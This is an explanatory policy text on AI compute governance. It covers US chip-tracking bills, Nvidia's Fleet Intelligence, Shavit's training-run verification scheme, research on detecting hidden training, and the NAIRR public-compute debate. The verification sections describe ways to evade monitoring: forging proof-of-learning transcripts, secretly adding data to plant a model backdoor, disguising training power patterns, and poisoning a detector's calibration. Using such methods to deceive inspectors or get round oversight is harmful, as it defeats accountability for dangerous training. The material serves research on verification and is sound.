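In spring 2025 Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat and former physicist who had designed chips, told Reuters that he was planning a bill that would make regulators write rules for tracking chips and would prevent unlicensed chips from starting up. That May, Senator Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, and then eight House members introduced the Chip Security Act, which covered only tracking. It would have required chipmakers to build a way to verify location into each chip before exporting it (Reuters, *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling*, 2025). It did not require a "kill switch" for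 disabling chips remotely.

Nvidia said in 2024 that it "cannot track products after they are sold". The remark was about second-hand units of its small Jetson computers, and HotHardware's *US Bill Aims To Crack Down On Smuggling NVIDIA's AI Chips* cited it when Foster announced his plan. In May 2025 Huang told reporters that there was "no evidence" of smuggling to China, according to The Wire China's *To Track or Not to Track*. Other critics attacked the bill directly. Hoefer's *Why Tracking The Location Of AI Chips Is a Mirage* (2025) accepted that diversion was a real problem but argued that location tracking was not yet a viable answer and could do more harm than good.

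American proposals for tracking chips soon threatened sales in China. On 31 July 2025 China's internet regulator cited them when it summoned Nvidia to explain alleged back doors in the H20, a chip made for the Chinese market. Nvidia replied that its chips had no back doors or kill switches and should not have any, because hackers could exploit them and customers would lose trust in American technology.

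A location check that the owner knows about is not a back door, because a back door is secret. But a Chinese buyer cannot easily confirm that Nvidia's signed firmware does only what Nvidia says. Shavit anticipated this problem in 2023 and recommended that chip designers publish the designs of their security hardware so that distrustful governments could examine them. The Chinese regulator published no technical evidence of a back door, and China had a commercial reason to steer buyers towards its own chips, so the regulator's complaint is weak evidence that the H20 has one. The complaint is better evidence that a tracking law gives foreign customers a reason, or an excuse, to buy elsewhere.

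### Nvidia's change of position

Later in 2025, Nvidia introduced Fleet Intelligence, free software that lets data centre operators monitor the health of their chips, use cryptography to confirm that the chips are genuine, and see where they are. Customers could choose whether to use it.

The industry continued to oppose a legal requirement. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Foster later told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's people had privately reacted with "yeah, of course we can do this", though they never put it in writing, according to Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026). Nvidia did not respond to the magazine, so this is only the account of Foster, a sponsor of the bill.

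On 30 November 2026, a week after its board reinstated Huang and days before he faced the Senate, Nvidia announced that it would require "neocloud" providers outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence, a tool that lets them prove the identity and location of their chips when BIS audits them. Neoclouds are companies whose main business is renting out AI chips. Nvidia also promised to keep checking customers' sites after delivery, and said it trusted Congress to decide which chips could go to countries of concern. Bloomberg described the announcement as a shift from the company's past opposition to tighter controls (cited in Stanciuc 2026, *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’*).

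The announcement settles most of the argument about feasibility, since Nvidia would be unlikely to make its customers use a tool that did not work. But Fleet Intelligence monitors just over 100,000 data-centre chips, a tenth of the number that Fist and Grunewald thought companies had already exported by 2023. The requirement is well suited to a neocloud like Megaspeed, because its chips would disappear from the records if it shipped them elsewhere. Trading companies that buy and resell servers do not have to install the software, because they are not neoclouds.

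Some customers may welcome the tool if it gets them chips sooner. Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at International Computer Concepts, an Illinois server company with a base in Malaysia, said his company would adopt it if that helped his customers win approval (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). He also worried that the new export rules were "vilifying an entire region". Three companies that develop location technology, and would profit from the bill, made a similar case to Congress in June, when they wrote that better verification would speed up export approvals and increase sales.

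At the Senate hearing on 3 December, Huang acknowledged that people were smuggling computers containing Nvidia chips into China. Nineteen months earlier, he had said there was no evidence of this. Shortly before the hearing began, Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to attach the Chip Security Act and two other export-control bills to the annual defence bill, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). His was the last approval the sponsors needed from congressional leaders. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, but as of 5 December it had not yet voted on this one.

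The text has become more flexible since 2025. According to Faisal, the Commerce Department would have to make rules for following exported AI chips, but it could choose between tracking their location and monitoring inventories. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists three methods in the draft: inspections of facilities, statements by the companies, and signals from the chips. Inspections would be close to what Fist and Grunewald proposed in 2023, and signals would use the delay method. Company statements are by far the cheapest of the three, but they can be false. In the Megaspeed case, Singapore suspects a false declaration about where servers were going.

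## Verifying what a training run did

Knowing where a chip is does not reveal what its owner does with it. The same cluster can train a model for medical research or one for breaking into computer networks. The two jobs differ only in their code and data, which nobody can see from outside the building. An inspector could find out by reading the developer's files, but those files are the most valuable secrets an AI company has. China and the United States would be even less willing to open them to each other's officials.

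In March 2023 Shavit described verification as a problem in which a developer has to convince an inspector that it broke no rule on large training runs, without revealing its model, data or methods. The developer might be a company answering to its own government, or a government answering to another. Shavit assumed that the developer would cheat if it expected to get away with it, and that it might be able to use a state's hackers.

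The rules could cover more than the amount of compute. They might forbid training on code for cyberattacks, or require a developer to stop once a model reached a certain score on a test of dangerous skills. Shavit also hoped that verification could replace some export bans. If the United States and China agreed on harmless uses for restricted chips, and American inspectors could confirm those uses, the US government would have less reason to withhold them.

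### Snapshots and transcripts

A large model does not fit in one chip's memory, so developers divide its weights among many chips, each of which holds an up-to-date piece of the model during training. In Shavit's design, the chip's firmware pauses work at random times and copies this piece to the developer's own storage. It also calculates a hash, a short number that changes if the data changes and can't be used to recover the data. Inspectors get only the hash. The timing has to be random because a developer that knew the schedule could load an innocuous model just before each snapshot.

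The developer also keeps a training transcript, which contains the code and settings, the training data in the order it was used, and full copies of the weights saved at regular intervals, called checkpoints. When an inspector finds a hash on a chip, the developer must produce the matching piece of the model and a transcript that accounts for it. A piece contains millions of numbers or more, so it would practically never fit the wrong training run by chance. Shavit would treat a refusal to cooperate as a sign of guilt, as financial auditors do.

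To keep the transcript secret, the two sides would use a small "trusted cluster" that both had examined, with no connection to the outside world and no permanent storage. The developer would load the transcript onto the cluster, which would check that it matched hashes reported earlier, run the inspector's tests and output only a pass or a fail. The cluster could check compliance with the rule itself in the same way, for example by running a benchmark test on the finished model.

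### Checking a transcript without repeating the run

Repeating every training run in full would take as much computation as the original runs. Even then, the final weights would not match exactly, because tiny hardware differences make identical runs diverge. Shavit turned to proof-of-learning, a method that Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021) had designed in *Proof-of-Learning* to settle disputes over who had trained a model. The checker picks some pairs of neighbouring checkpoints, repeats the training steps between them, and sees whether the result is close to the second checkpoint. A thief who has only the finished model would have to reconstruct the steps backwards, and Jia and colleagues argued that this takes at least as much work as training.

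How well such spot checks work depends on how much of the transcript is false. If a tenth of the segments are false, 22 randomly chosen ones give a 90 per cent chance of catching at least one:

1 − 0.9^22 ≈ 0.90

If only one segment in a thousand is false, the same 22 checks find it about 2 per cent of the time.

Other researchers soon found ways to forge the proofs with little compute. A forger can choose supposedly random starting weights that are already close to the finished model, or design training data that push the weights in the desired direction. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) still listed resistance to such attacks as unsolved. Shavit's version of the problem is harder than the original because a developer hiding a forbidden run can start from the real transcript and might be willing to use twice as much compute as honest training requires. A model thief lacks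 that transcript and gains nothing from a forgery that takes more compute than honest training.

In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023), Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud tried to close these gaps. Under their scheme, a hash of the whole dataset determines both the starting weights and the order of the data. Altering a single item changes both completely, so the developer cannot tailor the data to weights it has already chosen.

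They also found that a language model predicts text it has just trained on better than similar text it has never seen, and that this advantage soon fades. In a genuine transcript, the advantage for each batch of data therefore peaks at the checkpoint right after it, while invented checkpoints show no such peak. An inspector can look for the peaks using 1 per cent of the data. The new tests together use about 1.3 per cent as much compute as the original training, though an inspector still has to retrain suspicious segments.

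The tests exposed transcripts that joined two runs, filled gaps with made-up checkpoints or claimed data the model had not used. Secretly added data was harder to find. The memory test cannot detect it because the inspector does not know which text to look for. Retraining a segment reveals even small additions, but Choi and colleagues acknowledge that a developer could add a modest amount of data to a few segments and escape detection. A small addition can be enough to plant a backdoor, a hidden trigger that changes the model's behaviour.

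Their main experiments used a version of GPT-2 with 124 million weights, trained on 8.8 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). Training takes roughly six operations per weight per token:

6 × 1.24×10^8 × 8.8×10^9 ≈ 6.5×10^18 FLOP

Epoch's estimate for GPT-4 is about three million times higher. Encouragingly, the memory effect became clearer in published models of up to a billion weights, but it weakened towards the end of training. The scheme also excludes reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own attempts at a task, because the data from those attempts do not exist when training starts. This exclusion has become more serious because developers of frontier models rely on reinforcement learning much more now than in 2023.

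### How many chips to inspect

An inspector does not need to examine every chip, because one incriminating snapshot is enough. Shavit calculated how many randomly chosen chips, s, the inspector must examine in each checking period:

s ≥ [ln(1 − p) ÷ ln(1 − (H ÷ (a × T × C)) × (1 − e^(−f × Tm)))] × (Tm ÷ T)

The symbols are:

- p, the desired probability of catching the run
- H, the limit on training compute, in FLOP
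- a, the FLOP one chip can do in a day
- T, the length of the run in days
- C, the number of chips the developer owns
- f, the average number of snapshots a chip takes per day
- Tm, the number of days in a checking period

A snapshot from the first H operations of a run doesn't prove a violation, because the developer could have stopped there legally. The formula therefore gives the chance of catching a developer that continues for another H operations, to twice the limit. T is the time those additional operations take.

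Suppose that the limit is the compute used for GPT-3, and the developer owns 1,000 H100s. It spreads the forbidden stage over 365 days to use as few of them as possible. Inspectors come every 30 days, each chip takes a snapshot every ten days on average, and the inspectors want a 90 per cent chance of success. The number of chips doing the forbidden work is:

3.14×10^23 ÷ (8.64×10^19 × 365) ≈ 9.96 chips

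About 95 per cent of those chips will have taken at least one snapshot in a month. The chance that a single random inspection finds one is:

(9.96 ÷ 1,000) × (1 − e^(−0.1 × 30)) ≈ 0.0095

The number of inspections over the year is then:

ln(0.1) ÷ ln(1 − 0.0095) ≈ 242

Shavit's table rounds this up to 243, or about 20 a month. Inspectors would have to examine nearly a quarter of the developer's chips every year to catch a run the size of GPT-3. Larger runs occupy more chips and are much easier to find, as his figures for inspections per year show:

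| Training compute | 1,000 chips owned | 100,000 chips owned | 10 million chips owned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.14×10^23 FLOP (GPT-3) | 243 | 24,300 | 2.43 million |
| 2.56×10^24 FLOP (Google's PaLM) | 29 | 2,980 | 299,000 |
| 9.9×10^24 FLOP | 7 | 771 | 77,200 |
| 1.27×10^26 FLOP | Too few chips | 60 | 6,020 |

A developer trying to avoid detection gains little by using fewer chips for longer, since inspectors then have more chances to find them. Shavit found that making a run a hundred times longer lowers the chance of detection by less than 5 per cent. Spreading the work over more chips makes detection more likely. A government could hide a run more effectively by ordering several companies to lend a few chips each, so that no single inspection finds much. Inspectors can counter this by treating all the chips in the world as one stock and sampling from it.

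Shavit estimated how many inspectors this would require a few years after he wrote. He assumed 10 million chips worldwide, each three times as fast as an H100, and a training run of about 10^25 FLOP. Under those assumptions, roughly 232,000 chips would need to be checked each year. If each inspector checked 1,000 chips a year, that would take 232 inspectors, compared with about 280 at the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert nuclear material into weapons.

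The estimate shows that the job is not absurdly large, but it is too rough to use as a budget. It assumes that each inspector can check 1,000 chips a year, about four each working day, and it leaves out the people and computers needed to test the transcripts. The number of inspections is proportional to both the number of chips and their speed, and it falls as the limit rises. With the same 10 million faster chips, enforcing a limit of 1.27×10^26 FLOP would take about 18 inspectors, while a limit at GPT-3's level would take more than 7,000.

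### Gaps in the design

The largest gap Shavit described arises because scientists use the same chips for work unrelated to AI, such as climate modelling, and firmware has no simple way to tell whether a chip is training a neural network. Some chips would therefore have to be exempt from taking snapshots. The guarantee would then cover only the chips that the developer let inspectors monitor, and a developer that wanted to hide a training run would use the others. Shavit suggested that governments could press developers to submit a growing share of their chips for monitoring.

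Inspectors also could not reliably detect runs below a certain size, because these could use gaming processors or the older chips missing from Shavit's directory. Small runs would therefore go undetected, including those that adapt an existing large model to a harmful purpose. Shavit accepted this partly on principle, because policing small runs would mean monitoring people's home computers. The logs also would not show whether someone had copied a forbidden model's weights.

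He presented the design as a list of problems for others to solve. The central problem, designing a transcript test that takes little compute and is hard to pass with a false transcript, had no proven solution.

### The comparison with nuclear inspections

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) examined whether governments had ever accepted verification this intrusive. It covered three kinds of treaty: those against the spread of nuclear weapons, those limiting American and Soviet or Russian arsenals, and those banning nuclear tests. For each kind, the strongest verification system in wide use has had no known major failure. Baker did most of the research as a contractor for OpenAI's policy research team.

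The IAEA's nuclear inspectors at first concentrated on sites that governments had declared, and they missed secret facilities that Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria built. Part of Iraq's weapons programme was in buildings next to ones the inspectors visited, and outsiders discovered it only after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991. Governments then negotiated stronger agreements, the Additional Protocols, which gave inspectors better access to undeclared sites. Baker concluded that governments should start with a limited system for AI that they could easily extend, because all the strongest nuclear systems grew out of weaker ones.

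He also found precedents for protecting secrets during inspections. Under the New START treaty, American and Russian inspectors counted the warheads on each other's missiles through soft covers that hid their design. The two countries also told each other where their nuclear bases were, which is arguably more sensitive than the location of a data centre.

The record is good partly because few governments have tried to cheat. Baker described the Additional Protocols as nearly untested against secret weapons programmes, and he knew of no state that had tried to build a secret plant for making nuclear fuel while one was in force. He also noted limits to the analogy with AI. Enriching uranium scatters distinctive particles that inspectors can detect some distance away, and AI training has no obvious equivalent. Nuclear inspectors have never had to work out what a piece of software did. Governments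 negotiated the nuclear treaties after seeing what the weapons could do. Some of the dangers of AI were still speculative, so governments would probably accept less cost and intrusion to guard against them. The concentrated supply chain for chips is one difference that favours AI verification.

Baker expressed "qualified optimism", provided someone first developed a private, secure and affordable way to check the chips, a problem Shavit had left unsolved. The nuclear record suggests that rival governments might accept such a system if it worked, but it is not evidence that engineers can build one.

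### Research in 2025 and 2026

Two years later Baker, by then at RAND, returned to the subject with co-authors including Kulp, Heim and Brundage. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp et al., 2025) divided the task in two. Inspectors must check that a developer has described its declared work accurately, and that it is not doing other work in secret. The paper described six largely independent ways to do this. One uses security features in the chips, two use separate devices (taps on the network cables and sensors for signals such as power use), and three rely on people, through whistleblowers, staff interviews and national intelligence agencies.

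The methods that rely on people need little new technology, but nobody knows how well they would work against loyal employees. Baker and colleagues expected the technical methods to remain open to evasion without substantial further research. They wrote in July 2025 that many of the technologies had not been built or tested under attack.

Repeating part of a run on a trusted cluster is still a leading idea for verifying declared work. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) calls it an important mechanism. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), which surveys the options, lists Shavit's scheme and proof-of-learning among the methods that still require research and development. The method takes little compute, but *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) notes that it offers only statistical assurance.

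Zero-knowledge proofs, which use cryptography to prove that a calculation was done correctly without revealing the data, could give a firmer guarantee. Shavit rejected them in 2023 because they were far too slow for billions of weights. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) presents a version designed for training large language models. Even a perfect proof would cover only the training run that the developer chose to declare.

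*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes "compute accounting", which inspectors could use to rule out secret work. The developer proves what each of its declared jobs was and shows that together they add up to the full capacity of its data centres, leaving none for a hidden run. This is hard in practice because chips rarely work at full speed. If a developer truthfully declares jobs that take 35 per cent of nominal capacity, and the inspector believes 40 per cent is achievable, the missing 5 percentage points could be ordinary inefficiency or a secret training run a seventh the size of all the declared work.

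Sensors offer a separate check. During training, thousands of chips calculate together and then pause to exchange results, about once a second, so a data centre's power use rises and falls regularly. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes a way to track this pattern with a meter on the power supply, without access to the chips. From five minutes of readings, the method detected at least 96 per cent of training runs that the operator made no effort to hide, with a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent.

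Kimpson and colleagues then tried eight ways of hiding the rhythm, and only wildly varying the amount of work in each step succeeded. This hid up to 73 per cent of the five-minute readings, but the meter still detected at least 87 per cent of such runs over a full day. In small training experiments, varying the work this much also meant that the operator needed 93 to 267 per cent more compute to get an equally good model. These results are strong, but all the power readings came from a simulation, including a model of inference that the team built. The meter would also flag other kinds of work with a similar rhythm.

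Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clamped a probe around the power cable of one Nvidia H200 and recorded 23.4 hours of current. A program trained on the current from permitted work, in this case inference and idling, flagged anything that didn't match. It caught all 188 bursts of training hidden among inference tasks, usually within about three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

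If that false-alarm rate held for 10,000 chips, inspectors would get more than 1,100 false alarms an hour. A large training run should trigger alarms on many chips at once, so inspectors could ignore most of the false ones, but a test on one chip can't show how well this would work. The model in the test had only 168 million weights, and Kimpson did not test the detector against an operator who adapted to evade it. Kimpson also summarizes work by Rahman and Tajdari, whose detector used the chips' own readings. It was 98 per cent accurate in general but only 43 per cent accurate against one disguise it had not been trained on.

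Kimpson also showed how an operator could sabotage the check before it began. The program sets its alarm level from recordings of permitted work on the operator's own chip. When he slipped 18 five-second stretches of training, 90 seconds in total, into 340 stretches of permitted work, the program completely stopped detecting one form of hidden training. It raised no extra alarms and still caught undisguised training, so an inspector who tested only for those things would have thought it was working.

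Under another approach, the operator can run anything inside the data centre but must account for all the data that leaves it. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, designed a device that sits on the cables to the outside world and records a hash of all traffic. An inspector could later pick records at random and ask the operator to show, in a secure facility, that its declared work produced them. The researchers calculated that 3,200 such requests would have a 96 per cent chance of exposing an operator that had misreported one record in a thousand.

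The design avoids a problem in Shavit's, where both sides have to trust the same security hardware. Each side uses its own equipment, and passive optical splitters let the operator see everything that goes to the inspector. Cankaya and colleagues expect that a few engineers could build a demonstration device in a few months, but they have published only a specification. The specification does not cover repeating the declared work, and someone would still have to search the building for hidden transmitters.

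Treaty designers have not settled on any of these methods. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight sets of proposals. Seven include on-site inspectors, four include cryptographic proofs of training, and three include re-running declared work. The experiments so far leave out the hardest case, a working cluster of thousands of chips whose operator is determined to deceive the inspectors. Baker and colleagues called for pilot projects with AI companies and for teams of experts paid to break the proposed systems, so that tested tools would be ready if governments ever wanted a treaty.

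## Public computing for researchers: the National AI Research Resource

Advocates of public computing were more concerned about university scientists with too little compute than about the large users covered by inspections, customer checks and chip registries. By 2020, many of these scientists could not afford to repeat the experiments that AI companies were publishing, let alone run larger ones. In the United States, the advocates' plan became the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR).

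### The gap between firms and universities

Ahmed and Wahed (2020), in *The De-democratization of AI*, called the problem the "compute divide" and tried to measure it. They collected 171,394 papers from 57 leading computer science conferences and compared who published before and after 2012, the year AlexNet won the ImageNet contest. They treated 2012 as a natural experiment because few people had expected GPUs to matter so much. They used other areas of computer science, which deep learning had affected much less, to estimate what each group would otherwise have published on AI.

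Large technology firms published 44 more papers a year at each AI conference than estimated. Universities ranked in the world's top 50 published 40 more, partly by collaborating with those firms. Universities ranked between 201 and 300 published 14 fewer than estimated, and those ranked between 301 and 500 published 5 fewer.

Showing that compute was the cause is harder. Deep learning also needs large datasets and people with rare skills, and the firms had more of both. Ahmed and Wahed cited a count of 180 professors whom large firms hired away from North American universities between 2004 and 2018. To isolate the effect of compute, they compared the wording of papers and found that large firms wrote more about deep learning than either elite or other universities did. A shortage of either chips or deep learning specialists at universities would explain that. They claimed only that compute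 explains part of the gap, but still thought governments might have to provide a "national research cloud".

### Stanford's blueprint

Stanford was already campaigning for a national AI research resource. *Building a National AI Research Resource* (Ho, King and colleagues, 2021), commissioned by the university's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), set out the fullest version of its plan. HAI's summary of the paper traces the idea to a call in late 2019 by the institute's directors, Fei-Fei Li and John Etchemendy. Axios' *Stanford experts call for national resource for AI research* (2020) illustrated the cost of AI research with Google's chatbot Meena, which had taken nearly $1.5 million worth of computing to train. Another 21 universities joined the campaign, and Stanford lobbied Congress. The National AI Initiative Act of 2020, passed as part of the annual defence bill that became law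 in January 2021, created a task force to design the resource.

Ho and colleagues argued that universities do the basic research that companies later turn into products, and that companies will not do this research themselves because it can take decades to pay off. By one estimate they cite, 82 per cent of the algorithms in use came from federally funded universities and non-profits. Meanwhile, new AI PhDs were about as likely to go into industry as academia in 2011, but ten years later two-thirds went into industry and less than a quarter into academia. Salaries probably explain much of this shift, and public computing would not change them.

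The main choice was whether the government should build its own computers or buy time on commercial ones. Owning the hardware is cheaper if researchers use it almost constantly. Renting is quicker to set up, and many researchers already knew the cloud companies' software. Ho and colleagues recommended starting with subsidised cloud credits while building a publicly owned pilot system to test whether it could replace them. Russell Wald, a co-author, later said their research had found federal computing seven times cheaper than cloud credits under continuous use. In Stanford HAI's *New Report Details Costs and Structure of a National AI Research Resource* (2023), he favoured moving the programme towards government machines over time.

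Under the blueprint, any academic whose university allowed them to lead research projects would get a basic allowance of compute, and only those who needed more would have to apply. Canada already did this. It gave extra compute to about 15 per cent of eligible academics, and in 2021 needed only 80 volunteers to review 650 applications in about five months. Ho and colleagues left companies out, at least initially. Including them would have required officials to decide which of more than 31 million American small businesses were doing research.

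The paper discloses that Stanford's institute received money and cloud computing support from Amazon, Google, IBM, Microsoft and OpenAI, among others, and that Ho's laboratory had used credits from the three big cloud companies. Those three companies would have been the obvious sellers in the first stage of the plan.

### What the task force asked for

The task force started work in June 2021 with 12 members from government, universities and private organizations, including Li and a vice president of Google Cloud. The White House released the task force's final report on 24 January 2023.

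The NAIRR Task Force's *Strengthening and Democratizing the U.S. Artificial Intelligence Innovation Ecosystem* (2023) proposed a single website through which researchers could use many computers and datasets. National laboratories, universities and cloud companies would supply these under separate awards. The National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much American university research, would be the resource's administrative home, and an independent organization would handle daily operations. Students, academics, non-profits and government agencies could use it, as could small companies with federal research grants. A teacher who wanted about $1,000 worth of computing for a class would fill in a short form and get an answer within two weeks. Panels of other researchers would review requests for large projects every three months.

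The service would have an open zone and a secure one. The open zone would prioritize ease of use and suit classrooms and ordinary research. The secure zone would hold sensitive data, such as health records and confidential government statistics, under stricter controls on who could see it and what they could take out.

The budget was $2.6 billion over six years. Of this, $2.25 billion would pay for computing, data, software and training, about $370 million for the organization running the service, and $30 million for outside evaluation. The task force wanted to invest $750 million in new resources every two years and keep each set for six years, so that a third of the equipment would always be fairly new. In a typical award, 45 per cent of the money would go to buying equipment and the rest to running it.

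The task force based its cost estimate on what one federal agency spent on advanced computing between 2016 and 2021. About 19,000 people used the computers it funded, and they wanted more time than was available. Meeting their needs in full would have cost about $53 million per 1,000 users, or just over $1 billion in total. The task force assumed that AI researchers would need about as much as these users, and allowed for growth and for expenses other than computers.

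At full size, NAIRR would provide 140 to 180 million hours a year on servers with four GPUs each. That would give 150,000 people 1,000 hours each. Taking 150 million hours as a round figure:

150 million hours × 4 GPUs ÷ 8,760 hours per year ≈ 68,000 GPUs working all year

The yearly budget for resources was $375 million, or $2,500 for each of those 150,000 people. Since 1,000 hours on a four-GPU server is 4,000 GPU-hours, the programme would have had about 60 cents per GPU-hour, even if it spent nothing on data or training. That would hardly have covered cloud companies' list prices, so the capacity target depended on publicly owned machines or very large discounts.

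The task force also said that NAIRR could serve half as many people and use the remaining time for up to 120 projects a year on the scale of GPT-3. OpenAI released GPT-4 two months after the report came out. Epoch estimates that GPT-4 took about 64 times as much compute as GPT-3, so the same time would have been enough for about two projects a year on the scale of GPT-4.

### Would it enrich the cloud companies?

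AI Now Institute and Data & Society (2021), two research organizations critical of the technology industry, urged the task force to recommend against building shared computing at all. They argued that only the big technology companies had enough infrastructure, so the government would have to license it from them for years to come. A programme meant to reduce the companies' power would therefore send them public money and bring more researchers onto their platforms, whose tools shape how people do AI research.

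They found support for this in a remark by Etchemendy, one of the campaigners, who had told *Science* that building something like a supercomputer centre would be a "huge mistake" because it would be out of date within a few years. Eric Schmidt chaired the National Security Commission on AI, which also backed the idea, and its members included executives from Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle.

AI Now and Data & Society also objected that, whoever owned the chips, the plan treated AI research as the work of people who train large models. They thought it left out the lawyers, historians, anthropologists and community groups who study what AI does to people, and who need salaries more than GPUs. They wanted the money to go to scholarships, fellowships and research on the harms of AI, and doubted that helping more people build large models was good, given the models' biases and energy use. They also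 wanted the project paused until someone had worked out how to protect the privacy of people in government datasets.

The blueprint's supporters replied that doing nothing would leave the companies in charge. *Do we really want Facebook and Amazon to rule AI?*, an opinion article in The Hill by some of the blueprint's authors, presented the public cloud as a way to broaden access and revive non-commercial research. The supporters had a good answer on ownership, because national laboratories and universities already ran large publicly funded computers. The claim that there was no alternative to the technology companies was therefore too strong. However, contractors build those computers with commercial chips, so some of the money would still go to firms such as Nvidia.

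The reply to the second objection was weaker. The task force proposed an ethics board, provided for research on auditing and bias, and wanted social scientists among its advisers. But about 85 per cent of its proposed budget was for computing and other resources, which are of little use to researchers who need salaries, such as historians. AI Now's co-executive director, Sarah Myers West, was still sceptical in Marketplace's *Who benefits from a national AI program?* (2024), after the programme had started.

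After surveying more than 400 AI researchers, CSET raised another concern, that subsidising compute alone might widen the gaps between researchers, because those most likely to say they needed more compute already used a lot of it. The survey team told AIhub that most researchers would have preferred NAIRR simply to give out more grants. They also acknowledged that people without much compute had settled into subjects that did not need it, and that the next generation might choose differently. A basic allowance for everyone, as in the Stanford plan, would at least stop the heaviest users from taking everything. CSET did not oppose large allocations as such, and its *Recommendations for the National AI Research Resource Task Force* had asked for enough capacity for some PhD researchers to work at the scale of the largest private models.

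### Lending models instead of machines

People in the oversight camp also worried that public computing would let more people train powerful models, some of which might be dangerous. In *Compute Funds and Pre-trained Models* (2022), Anderljung, Heim and Shevlane suggested that NAIRR also give academics access to models that companies had already trained. Researchers would use these models through an application programming interface (API), which lets someone send requests to a model on another organization's computers without getting a copy of it.

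The main attraction was cost. Training Google's PaLM had cost an estimated $9 million to $17 million, but asking an existing model questions was very cheap. Anderljung and colleagues looked at a published study of anti-Muslim bias in GPT-3. They assumed that it had used 10,000 prompts and 10,000 answers, each about 20 tokens long. At OpenAI's price of $0.06 per 1,000 tokens:

10,000 × (20 + 20) tokens × $0.06 ÷ 1,000 = $24

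At a deliberately high estimate of $100 per study, giving each of the roughly 19,000 AI PhD students in the United States enough for five studies would cost $9.5 million, about as much as training Gopher, a language model that DeepMind built in 2021. The comparison suits research that examines finished models, but is much less helpful for research on new ways of training them.

An API also lets the host refuse certain requests, watch for suspicious use, and make researchers apply separately for the riskiest models. NAIRR could host models trained on its own computers in the same way, so that academics could share their work without publishing the weights. GovAI also advised the task force to require additional review for researchers who wanted larger amounts of compute.

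The main difficulty was persuading companies to give researchers access to their models. Anderljung and colleagues suggested paying them, and hoped that some would want outside scientists to confirm their claims about safety. But a company can also withdraw access, and might do so if a researcher's findings embarrassed it. AI Now's complaint about dependence on industry therefore applies even more strongly to borrowed models than to rented chips. In 2023, Meta provided an alternative by publishing the weights of its Llama 2 models. Researchers could then study a large model's internals on their own or public machines, although Meta could no longer control what anyone did with the copies.

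The task force did plan to examine large requests more closely than small ones, but mainly to share out scarce computing time. Its ethics reviews concentrated on privacy, civil rights and civil liberties. It also wanted researchers to make mature results freely available where possible, which is hard to reconcile with keeping risky models behind an API.

### The British review

Britain had the same argument on a smaller scale. In March 2023, the government's Future of Compute Review recommended an AI Research Resource for British researchers. *Future of compute review*, a submission of evidence held in Cambridge's repository, had asked the reviewers to give academics more compute and to consider how the government could monitor how that compute was used.

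Whittlestone, Avin and colleagues, in *Response to the UK's Future of Compute Review*, welcomed the new resource but complained that the review had almost nothing to say about governing compute. It acknowledged in one short paragraph that applications using a lot of compute posed new risks, and recommended nothing to deal with them. Heim, Anderljung and Sastry were among the co-authors. They made four proposals:

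- researchers who wanted large amounts of public compute would have to show that they would use it responsibly, or accept outside review;
- companies would report training runs above a very high threshold, and might later need a licence for them;
- compute providers would check the identity of their largest customers;
- the British resource would offer API access to frontier models as well as computing time.

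The first and last proposals show how closely oversight could be tied to providing compute. A government that hands out compute can attach conditions without passing a law, because applying is voluntary. Those conditions do not bind a company with its own data centres, so the other two proposals targeted companies and their suppliers.

Britain went ahead with the resource. *Strategic Assets* (2026), a page from the British government's AI investment fund, Sovereign AI, lists four criteria for access, none of which concerns risk: strategic relevance to the country, technical quality and ambition, a plan for growth, and a real need for compute. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Mapping global approaches to public compute* (2024) describes similar spending in the European Union, China and India. It uses the term "public compute" for all policies that spend public money to give particular groups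 access to compute.

### The American pilot

The task force had suggested starting with a small pilot while Congress arranged the money. The executive order of October 2023 required NSF to launch one, and it opened in January 2024. According to the Center for AI Policy's *A Potential Force Multiplier for AI Research Investments*, the pilot had $30 million in federal funding as well as donations from companies, including $20 million in compute credits. AI Now had expected public money to flow to the technology companies, but in the pilot some companies contributed resources themselves. AI Now's warning about dependence still applies, because the credits introduce researchers to the donors' platforms.

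CSET's *The NAIRR Pilot* estimated the computing power of the first six systems, all at national laboratories and universities. Together they could manage about 3.77×10^18 FLOP/s, which CSET equated to roughly 5,000 H100s. If they had worked as a single machine at 40 per cent of that speed, with no other users, they could have trained GPT-4 in about five months:

2×10^25 FLOP ÷ (3.77×10^18 FLOP/s × 0.4) ≈ 1.3×10^7 seconds ≈ 153 days

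In practice they were separate systems in different places, with many other people waiting to use them.

The pilot reached more than 400 research teams and educators in 48 states in its first 18 months, according to NSF's *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource* (2025). NSF was working with 14 other agencies and 28 private partners, some of which contributed models as well as computing, so researchers got part of what Anderljung and colleagues had proposed. Bruch (2026), in *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem*, put the total at about 900 teams and educators in all 50 states after two and a half years. The number of individual users is higher, since a team can have many members, and NSF refers to thousands of innovators and students, but the task force had planned for 150,000 users.

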